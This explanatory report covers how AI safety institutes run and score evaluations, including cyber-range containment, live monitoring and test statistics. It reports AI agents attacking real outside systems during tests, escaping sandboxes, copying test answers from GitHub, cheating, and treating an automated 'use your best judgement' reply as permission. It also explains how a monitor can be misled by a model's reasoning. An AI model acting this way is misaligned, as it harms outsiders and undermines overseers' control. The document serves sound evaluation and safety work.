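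AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses but shared their findings as they worked. Both have an interest in the outcome, since AISI designed the test and Anthropic built the model. An outside review would help, and AISI said in August that it intended METR to conduct one. AISI was still giving METR the transcripts and access it needed when Järviniemi and colleagues wrote. AISI's publications list did not include a METR review by 25 November, though METR might publish its findings elsewhere. METR is also not fully independent of AISI, since it uses Inspect and had AISI's help with its sandboxes.

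### Monitoring a run as it happens

Live monitoring is the least proven of AISI's three changes. It requires a program, often a second language model, that tracks the agent's steps and can stop it. Designers must decide what the monitor examines, and each option has a weakness.

A monitor can examine network traffic. In a cyber test, this is more practical than looking for malicious commands, because the agent is supposed to attack and nearly every command would raise an alarm. The monitor only has to check whether a connection goes outside the range. But if the testers have allowed a public site such as GitHub, checking the address is not enough, and the monitor also has to assess what the agent is doing there.

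It can also read the model's reasoning, which may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. The July incident points to a weakness in this method. If the model reasons that its target is simulated, a monitor that accepts this will let the attack through. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in one of its own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's mistaken reasoning justified its actions.

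If a monitor stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong, the testers have to repeat the run or accept a score that is too low. If a monitor only alerts a person, someone has to be on duty for as long as the runs last, including nights and weekends (the July runs began on a Saturday).

On 23 July, two days before the incident began, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. At the time, its own cyber tests had no live monitor built for them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

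OpenAI is more confident about its current monitors. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports its claim that they catch every attempt to get round its security. But that claim comes from OpenAI's tests of its own system, in which some models escaped their sandboxes through software bugs. OpenAI expects that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It describes several layers: a sandbox that limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine around the work, a barrier that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and monitoring.

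### Which tests need the live internet?

The usual argument for open internet access is that containment makes a test unrealistic. A real attacker can search the web and download tools, so an agent tested without the internet may look less dangerous than it is. AISI gave a similar reason for its set-up in July.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, even for cyber ranges. The target network is simulated, so the agent can reach it without the internet, and testers can store copies of the tools and documentation it needs. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored version of the web instead of the live one, according to TechCentral.ie. A stored copy is incomplete and goes out of date, and an agent can't use it to rent a server or open an account. If those steps matter to the attack under study, testers can build imitations inside the range. That takes work, and a poor imitation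 could make the agent fail even if it has the skills being tested.

Open internet access can also make a test less accurate. An agent may find the answers online. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bypassed the restrictions of a sandbox based on AISI's framework and copied test answers from GitHub. In July, agents also used what earlier agents had left online, so some runs no longer measured what one agent could do alone. An agent that spends hours pursuing a programmer unconnected to the test reveals little about its ability to break into the range. In all these cases, tighter containment would have made the test more accurate as well as safer.

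Some tests depend on outside services. AISI mentions studying how agents respond to hostile web content, and tasks in which agents consult documentation, work with code repositories or use other companies' tools. These tests rarely need access to the whole internet. Testers can write the hostile pages themselves, so that they know exactly what the agent read, and can provide stored copies of documentation and code. A live connection is easier to justify for a commercial service that nobody can copy, but it can be limited to that service and use an account created for the test.

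Testers have to check that a sandbox meant to be offline has no internet access. Irregular's agents had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target's name also matched a real domain, and the model appears to have mistaken the real website for part of the exercise. A test connection from inside the sandbox before the first run could have exposed the error. Testers can also give fictional companies domain names that nobody can register.

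Scientists who signed an open letter in October want disconnection to be the default for models that can find and exploit software flaws. According to InfoCom, the letter has 499 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and applies whether an organisation is developing, running or testing such models. It also asks for an international body to set containment standards and for organisations to record and publish their failures. AISI's new rule that testers must justify internet access comes close to the demand for default disconnection. Anthropic has also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. Such connections need not be open to the agent, however.

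Realism and containment conflict most in propensity tests, which need a situation that looks ordinary to the model. AISI has warned that a model can recognise a stripped-down sandbox as a test because it is so empty. A live internet connection would make the sandbox more convincing, but it would also expose people outside the test to the behaviour that the testers are looking for.

Simulation is an alternative, and AISI's replays show that it can work, since several models continued the attack in a made-up environment. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often models attack outsiders during a cyber exercise. But they left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trusted. Opus 5.5, the only model in the comparison that did not attack, may have behaved well partly because it also recognised the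 simulation, as its reasoning more often raised the possibility that it was being tested. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. In the meantime, the researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are not real, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and some models have made the same mistake in ordinary use.

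## How a test run is designed and a model's full ability drawn out

Two institutes can give the same model the same questions and report very different scores if one writes a better prompt or lets the model work longer. Shared guidance on these choices is recent. On 30 January 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March. The Network still cited the document as a draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

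The draft covers benchmarks that software can run and score without a person judging each answer. It applies to agents as well as plain language models, and its practices are voluntary. In November, NIST opened comments on a separate draft about uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide that builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside testers who reuse existing evaluations. It mainly covers capability tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards and propensities, studies with human participants, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves the problems of testing agents to other documents, so it is of limited use for the cyber tests that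 make up much of AISI's published work.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an attacker find security flaws in software. It has a benchmark of 100 short programs, each with one flaw, and the model has to name the faulty line.

### From the objective to the plan

The Network asks testers to start by writing down why they are testing. The right test depends on that purpose. A minister who wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one needs a fair comparison, while a developer who wants to know what a skilled attacker could do with the new model needs a test that draws out its best performance.

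Next, the testers define the construct precisely, for example as "locating a memory error in an unfamiliar program of under 200 lines" rather than "finding flaws". The definition should also list what it excludes, such as writing the code that exploits the error. If an item needs two skills, the testers should measure them separately where they can. Otherwise a model that spots the flaw but miscounts the lines will appear to have missed the flaw.

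Testers then choose the tasks, usually after surveying existing benchmarks. They read some items by hand and check that the difficulty is suitable, because a benchmark is no use for comparing recent models if they all score 95 per cent. They also need to judge how closely the tasks resemble the real concern. An attacker may have to search a million lines of code, so success with short programs is only indirect evidence. A line number is very easy for a machine to score, but the Network warns that automation tempts testers to measure whatever is easy to score.

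AISI plans the experiments and drafts the report before the model arrives, which is a form of preregistration. In the Network's definition, testers also review and approve both the plan and the draft. Without preregistration, testers could try five ways of scoring and publish the most striking result, perhaps without realising it. The Network considers preregistration best practice but mentions it only in its glossary. It doesn't explain how to combine a fixed plan with elicitation, which requires testers to change prompts as they go. Testers could preregister the rules instead of the prompts: which items are for practice, how many prompts they may try, how they will choose between them, and which score they will report.

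### Pilot runs

Testers should begin with a few items to check that the software works, saves complete logs and produces scores in the expected range. The Network recommends alternating between small runs to find bugs and larger runs to confirm the fixes. In the example, a small run might show that the scorer accepts "14" but rejects "line 14". If the testers had started with the full benchmark, they could have paid for 100 answers and recorded most of the correct ones as failures.

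### Elicitation

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Testers can remove ambiguities, ask the model to work in steps, or adjust the format to what the model handles best. They can do this by hand or have another language model propose variants.

Tools and scaffolds can make a larger difference. In the example, a model that can run the program may find the flaw by watching where it crashes. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists generating several answers and picking the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

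Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can set how much effort the models put into that reasoning. More effort usually helps, especially in advanced mathematics, but it costs more. Another setting, temperature, controls how random the model's choice of words is. Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different answers, partly because of how providers batch requests.

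The number of attempts also affects the score. A model that solves an item on 20 per cent of attempts has a 67 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five. The five-attempt figure is more relevant to an attacker who can check each suggestion, and the single-attempt figure to a user who has to trust the first answer.

Refusals are harder to deal with if the developer hasn't supplied a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Testers may then try jailbreaks, and the Network wants them to record the methods and their effects. The Network acknowledges that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, so testers have to look for them in the transcripts. A keyword search finds stock phrases but is more likely to miss a deliberately vague answer.

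Finally, a model may do badly because of how it is run. A provider may have stored its weights with less precision to save memory (quantisation), shortened the text it can take in, or wrapped the user's messages in the wrong template. Institutes that host a model themselves are especially prone to these mistakes, but commercial providers make them too. The Network suggests running the few items set aside for exploration and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. Five items are enough to spot a model that produces nonsense, but too few to detect a drop in its success rate from 60 to 50 per cent. A longer comparison on a public benchmark would be more sensitive.

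### Why testers keep some items back

Testers choose between prompts by comparing scores, which depend partly on luck. The score that led them to choose a prompt therefore tends to overstate how well the model performs with it. The Network calls tuning on the same test items used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

It recommends dividing the benchmark into three separate sets. Testers experiment by hand on two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the items, and keep 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the reported result. Testers might split the 100 programs into sets of 4, 72 and 24.

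Suppose the testers try 20 equally good prompts on all 100 items without the split, and the model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each item with any of them. The standard deviation of each score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate. The winning prompt will therefore score around 49 per cent, and the testers will report a nine-point improvement that is due entirely to chance.

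With the split, luck still inflates the winner's score during tuning, to about 51 per cent on the 72 tuning items. But its expected score on the 24 unseen items is 40 per cent, which is correct.

Luck is only part of the problem. A tester who reads a failed attempt may notice that the program uses an obscure library and add an explanation of that library to the prompt. The model then solves that item, but the explanation doesn't help with programs that don't use that library.

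The split makes the result less precise. With 24 items, the reported score in this example would fall between 30 and 50 per cent only about 70 per cent of the time. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. With 10,000 items, testers could tune on a few hundred and report on the rest. Testers can also use the unseen items only once, because if they dislike the result and go back to adjusting the prompt, those items become tuning data.

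### Larger token budgets

Testers usually limit the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model can read and write in one attempt, because tokens cost money. Until recently, raising the limit rarely changed the result, because models got stuck early. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true of the newest models. Inference scaling is the improvement a model shows when it can use more computing while working on a task.

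AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before November 2025 and models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Both let the models condense their earlier work so that they could continue past the amount of text they can hold at once.

Both older and newer models did better with a larger token budget, but the newer ones made more use of it. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens gained about as much as going from 1 to 2 million but used 25 times as many extra tokens.

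An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which a national institute can afford. AISI cautioned that its samples were too small for precise success rates and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond cybersecurity. It tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks from five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the usual published limit and, separately, the gain from allowing more than one submission. The two gains overlap, so adding them together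 would count some of the improvement twice.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Gain from the higher limit, in points | Gain from repeated submissions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
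| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely. Testers already use large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the small gains there don't show that budgets are unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two benchmarks.

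The gains from repeated submissions are somewhat overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone writing an attack program gets such feedback by seeing whether the program works, but someone asking for medical advice usually has no way to check the answer.

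Tight token budgets hold models back most on long tasks, since the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. They therefore lower estimates of the time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, as AISI had earlier put the longest task in its cyber suite at 12 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 per cent faster at the larger budget. A government that follows only low-budget scores may underestimate both what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

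### What a failure shows

A capable model can fail a test because of a poor prompt, too small a budget or errors in how it is served. Its score is therefore a lower bound on its ability, unless it cheated.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from an earlier generation of models. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when given several. Barnett and Thiergart thought that future models might depend less on special scaffolds, and they may be right. But in AISI's results the newest models gain the most from larger budgets, which suggests that weak elicitation can still hide much of a model's ability.

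Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing, however thorough, cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. They say testers can still make a limited claim about how an attacker could misuse the model, if they can reliably get more out of it than that attacker could. An institute has some advantages, such as access to versions without safeguards and the chance to fine-tune. It might be able to show that an amateur with a few hundred dollars could not use the model to carry out a certain attack. Showing this for a hostile state would be much harder, because the state may have more money and expertise than the institute.

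Even the limited claim can go out of date. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that better scaffolds or further training could make an open-weight model much more dangerous after its release, and that a developer can't reproduce the whole research community's work in advance. It suggests repeating the tests periodically as conditions change.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart proposed a stricter remedy. Regulators would require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that elicitation was adequate, and would halt development if the developers could not. Barnett and Thiergart also believed that many of these assumptions could not yet be justified, so their rule might have stopped much of the work on advanced models.

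AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as its budget grows. If performance levels off, that is better evidence of a limit than a single failure, but the limit may apply only to that set-up. On HealthBench, for example, a tester who allowed only one submission would have missed 14 points, although more tokens barely raised the score.

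### Equal settings or the best settings for each model

Testers should always score different models' answers by the same rule. Whether the models should also get the same prompts and budgets depends on the purpose of the test. If a minister wants to know whether a new model is better than its predecessor, equal settings make it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. If the question is what an attacker could achieve, testers should tune the set-up for each model, because a prompt that suits one may work badly with another.

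Tuning can bias a comparison between models. If testers spend two weeks tuning the new model and one day tuning the old one, part of the difference in scores comes from the extra tuning. They can reduce this bias by giving each model the same number of trial prompts and the same tuning items.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, so that readers can see how the gap between models changes. A single low limit is cheaper and can still be useful. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI capped every model at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. The NIST draft gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example limit for comparing agents, according to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026). Such a limit may suit an agency choosing between products, but it is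 probably far too low for estimating the most a model can do in a long cyberattack.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost 10 dollars each and two succeed, the cost per success is 50 dollars. This figure should fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows what an attack would cost someone who spends efficiently. A well-funded attacker may be willing to pay much more for a rare success, so testers who stop at the cheapest budget can underestimate the danger.

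### The final run and its record

After tuning, the testers freeze the protocol and run it on the unseen items, usually several times per item so that they can report the uncertainty. If they find a bug, they should document it and decide whether to repeat the affected runs.

The Network asks testers to keep more than the final score. To repeat the run, another institute would need:

- the exact model version, the provider that ran it and any known details of how it did so;
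- the version of the evaluation and of its code, along with the tools and the sandbox settings;
- the prompts, temperature, reasoning effort, token and turn limits, and number of attempts;
- whether safeguards were active, and any jailbreaks the testers used;
- the division of the items into sets, and the settings that testers tried and rejected;
- the scoring rule and, if an LLM judge applied it, the judge's instructions and logs;
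- full transcripts, labelled as debugging, tuning or final runs.

Readers who know that the testers tried 20 prompts, and on which items, can judge how much luck may have affected the choice. Testers can easily leave the rejected settings out of a report because they seem like failed work.

Even a complete record does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the run. The developer may have withdrawn that version of the model or may refuse to give another institute access. If the test items are secret, the first institute also has to decide whether to trust the other with them.

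## Safety metrics and the uncertainty in them

After a test, an institute summarises its record of successful and failed runs in a few numbers. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, testers can truthfully report 30 per cent, 92 per cent or 7 per cent, depending on the formula they use.

### Accuracy, success rate and repeated attempts

Accuracy is the number of items a model gets right divided by the total number of items. The success rate is c/n, where c is the number of successful runs and n is the total number of runs. When testers run each item several times, they usually average within each item first and then across items, so that items with more runs don't count for more.

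Neither figure shows which items the model failed, or whether it failed because it refused. Both give a trivial slip and a dangerous mistake the same weight. They also don't show what happens if someone simply tries again. For that, testers use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 runs, testers could pick 252 different groups of five. If 3 runs succeeded, 21 of those groups contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 per cent.

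The chance of success on all k attempts has a similar formula:

success on all k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Ten runs make 45 possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in 3 of them, so the estimated chance of two successes in two attempts is about 7 per cent.

A simpler calculation treats 30 per cent as the true success rate and gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, as the chance of at least one success in five attempts. Over many repetitions of the test, the simpler formula's estimates are too low on average, while the counting formula's average is correct. Either formula can be far off in a single test.

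Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. That assumption may not hold outside the laboratory, where a failed first attack can alert the target and make the second harder. Pass@k also leaves out the consequences of failed attempts and whether the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Requiring success on all k attempts is a strict standard when k is large, since one failure means the standard isn't met.

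### Steps completed and time horizons

For long tasks, testers often report the average number of steps completed, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, where each s is the number of steps the agent finished in one of n runs. This gives credit for partial progress even when the agent never finishes the task and its success rate is zero. But it treats all steps as equally hard and equally important. It also hides variation between runs. In a 32-step attack, an agent that always stops after step 16 has an average of 16, and so does one that completes the attack in half its runs and no steps in the rest, but only the second is a threat to the network.

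A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. Testers first establish how long each task takes a skilled person. They then fit a curve to the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t hours:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number a describes how well the model does on a one-hour task, and b describes how steeply its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve gives an even chance, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it gives four chances in five:

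50 per cent horizon = 2^(a/b)

80 per cent horizon = 2^((a − 1.39)/b)

A model with a = 2 and b = 1 has a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about an hour and a half. A model with a = 1 and b = 0.5 has the same 50 per cent horizon, but its 80 per cent horizon is only 35 minutes. Someone who can tolerate failures may care mostly about the 50 per cent horizon, while someone who has to depend on the model may care mostly about the 80 per cent horizon.

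Time horizons are measured in human working time, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work unattended for four hours. A horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on, so a result from a cyber suite doesn't show how well a model would do laboratory work. The estimate becomes unreliable when a model solves nearly every task, because too few failures remain to fit the curve accurately. AISI's 14-hour estimate for the most capable models probably has this weakness.

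Trends in the horizon are more reliable in one respect, because overestimating every human time by the same factor makes all the horizons too long but doesn't change their doubling time. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* estimated that doubling time at roughly eight months for some cyber tasks. By May 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

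### Attack success and unwanted behaviour

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks on a model's safeguards divided by the number of attempts. If testers try ten jailbreaks on each of 100 forbidden requests and 50 of the 1,000 attempts work, the rate is 5 per cent. But if those successes are for 50 different requests, an attacker who tries all ten jailbreaks gets an answer to half of the requests. Testers therefore have to state whether they are counting attempts or requests.

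The attack success rate does not measure how harmful the answers were or how much skill the attack took, and it leaves out attacks that nobody tried. AISI partly makes up for this by also reporting how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards.

The rate of an unwanted behaviour is usually the share of runs in which it occurs. Counting actions instead can give a higher figure, because one run can contain several. AISI's July incident involved 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is 8 per cent of runs but 16 actions per 100 runs.

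A safety metric also depends on the definition of the behaviour it measures. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that serves the task's goal, and by that definition GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempted cheating was 12.6 per cent. Counting only successful attempts would give the same rate or a lower one. The rate doesn't distinguish reading a forbidden file from attacking someone else's server.

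### A fixed benchmark or the wider class of questions

A model's score of 70 per cent on a 100-question benchmark can be read as its accuracy on those 100 questions or on all potential questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. CAISI produced the February 2026 report (NIST AI 800-3) with another part of NIST.

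The two readings usually share a best estimate but have different uncertainty. Suppose testers run each of the 100 items 5 times and the mean accuracy is 0.70. Some items are harder than others, and the variance of their true success rates is 0.10. The model also gives different answers to the same item on different runs, and this within-item variance averages 0.11. (The two add up to 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3, as they must when every answer is either right or wrong.)

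For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so only the variation between runs contributes to the standard error, the typical size of the chance error:

√(0.11 / 500) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

For generalized accuracy, the testers might also have drawn easier or harder items:

√(0.10 / 100 + 0.11 / 500) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 67 to 73 per cent for the fixed benchmark and from 63 to 77 per cent for the wider class.

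Repeating the same items makes the estimated score on the fixed benchmark more precise, but it soon stops improving the estimate for the wider class of items. Even if the testers repeated the same 100 items endlessly, the standard error for the wider class would stay above 3.1 points. If they used their 500 runs on 500 different items, it would fall to about 2 points. New items take more work, though, because someone has to write them.

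Many testers estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of items. NIST's *New Report* explains that this makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on the fixed set of test items. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider class of similar items, though more runs per item could narrow it. NIST also observes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider class.

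On the expert-level tasks in AISI's cyber evaluation, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The whole suite has 95 tasks in four tiers. Even if all 95 were expert tasks, a between-item variance of 0.10 would give each model's average a standard error of more than 3 points as an estimate for the wider class of expert tasks. The 2.8-point gap is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at expert hacking in general. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, because both models faced the same tasks and some of the error from task selection would cancel out.

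The wider interval depends on the assumption that the items resemble a random sample of the class, which no formula can check. If every program in a benchmark is written in the same language, the interval does not cover programs in other languages.

### What mixed models add

To separate the difficulty of the items from the ability of the models, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which are established in other fields but uncommon in AI testing. A simple version resembles the time-horizon curve:

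log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27 per cent chance for an item of difficulty 2. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each model's ability as a separate fixed number but treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. When several models answer the same items, each model's answers add information about how hard the items are.

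Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 22 advanced language models. The language models answered three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages but had narrower intervals. An institute could therefore get the same precision from fewer runs.

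The analysis also found that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for models and for people, or the labels may be wrong even for people.

Models can have the same average score on two tasks but different patterns of failure. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83 per cent on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Models tended to get the same table question right or wrong on each run, and scores differed more between questions. On the fallacies, results for a single question varied more from run to run. A tester could look for what the failed table questions have in common, but would find fewer consistent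 failures to examine among the fallacies.

The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and if they are wrong, the narrow interval may be misleading. The simple version gives each item one difficulty for all models, although a model may be unusually good at a particular kind of item. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that an apparent difference between agents may be such an interaction between agent and task, and recommends splitting the variance to find out. Mixed models offer some ways to check the assumptions, and the checks can also expose faults in the benchmark.

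AISI released its own tool for this kind of analysis, HiBayES, in 2025. It handles data with several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subjects. Such methods work best with many items and several models, and help little when a test consists of ten runs of one long attack.

### Small samples

Institutes often have only ten runs because long agent tasks are expensive. For 3 successes in 10 independent runs, the exact 95 per cent interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, the chance of 3 or more successes would be about 2.5 per cent, as would the chance of 3 or fewer if the true rate were 65 per cent. The common shortcut of taking about two standard errors each way gives an interval of about 2 to 58 per cent. When every run fails, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known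 exactly.

The uncertainty carries over into pass@k. The ten runs give an estimated 92 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts, but they are compatible with anything from 29 to more than 99 per cent.

Small differences between models mean little when each model is run only a few times. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. These results showed that both models could complete the attack, but not which was better at it. If the true success rates were 30 and 20 per cent, testers would need about 290 runs of each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before choosing the number of test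 items, and publishing every result with a measure of its uncertainty.

Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty about a model's success rate. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed a harder simulation in all 12 runs. With so few runs, the exact confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 74 per cent.

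An institute can save runs by stopping a test once it has learned enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that works with Inspect. It stops sampling when the interval around an estimate is narrow enough or has stopped changing; otherwise the test runs to its full budget. Optstop bases this decision on the precision of the estimate instead of the score, because stopping as soon as testers liked the score would bias the result.

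In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, optstop saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, describes a typical plan of 200 items with 10 runs each. At those rates, between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 runs would remain. Sixty runs may be enough to estimate an average, but they can't support a claim about each of the 200 items. AISI accepts that a plan with fewer runs would save less, though saving even a few runs can matter when each is long.

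Stopping a test early is most dangerous when success is rare. If a model fails its first 20 runs, its success rate appears to be precisely estimated at zero, but one success in the next 200 might be the most important result of the test. Optstop therefore calls for more data when the estimated rate is below 1 per cent.

### Events that never happened in the test

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of doing something dangerous in a run. The chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is close to 3/n, so after n runs without the event, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs leave an upper bound of 3 per cent. (A two-sided interval is a little more cautious and puts the limit near 3.7/n.)

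Three per cent is a high rate for a serious failure in a model with millions of users. Testers need 30,000 runs without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, which is affordable for short questions but not for long agent tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) put the median GPT-6.2 Astra run at 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. At that price, a bound of 1 per cent would cost about $50,000 and a bound of 1 in 10,000 about $5 million.

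The bound is also too low if the runs are not independent. If 100 runs consist of 10 scenarios repeated 10 times, and the scenario largely determines what the agent does, the testers have closer to 10 observations than 100, and the bound is nearer 26 per cent than 3 per cent.

### The September 2026 rates of unrequested attacks

In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports these propensity rates but not the number of runs.

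The percentages would fit 14 attacks in 48 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 3 in 48 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though they would also fit larger numbers of runs. If each model had 48 runs, the exact confidence intervals would be about 17 to 44 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 1 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between those two models would then probably be real, but GPT-5.5's zero would be hard to distinguish from GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3 per cent. More runs would narrow the intervals, so a rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

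The rates also depend on how AISI set up the test. It switched off the models' cyber classifiers. When it rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A plain "no" might have produced a different rate. AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation.

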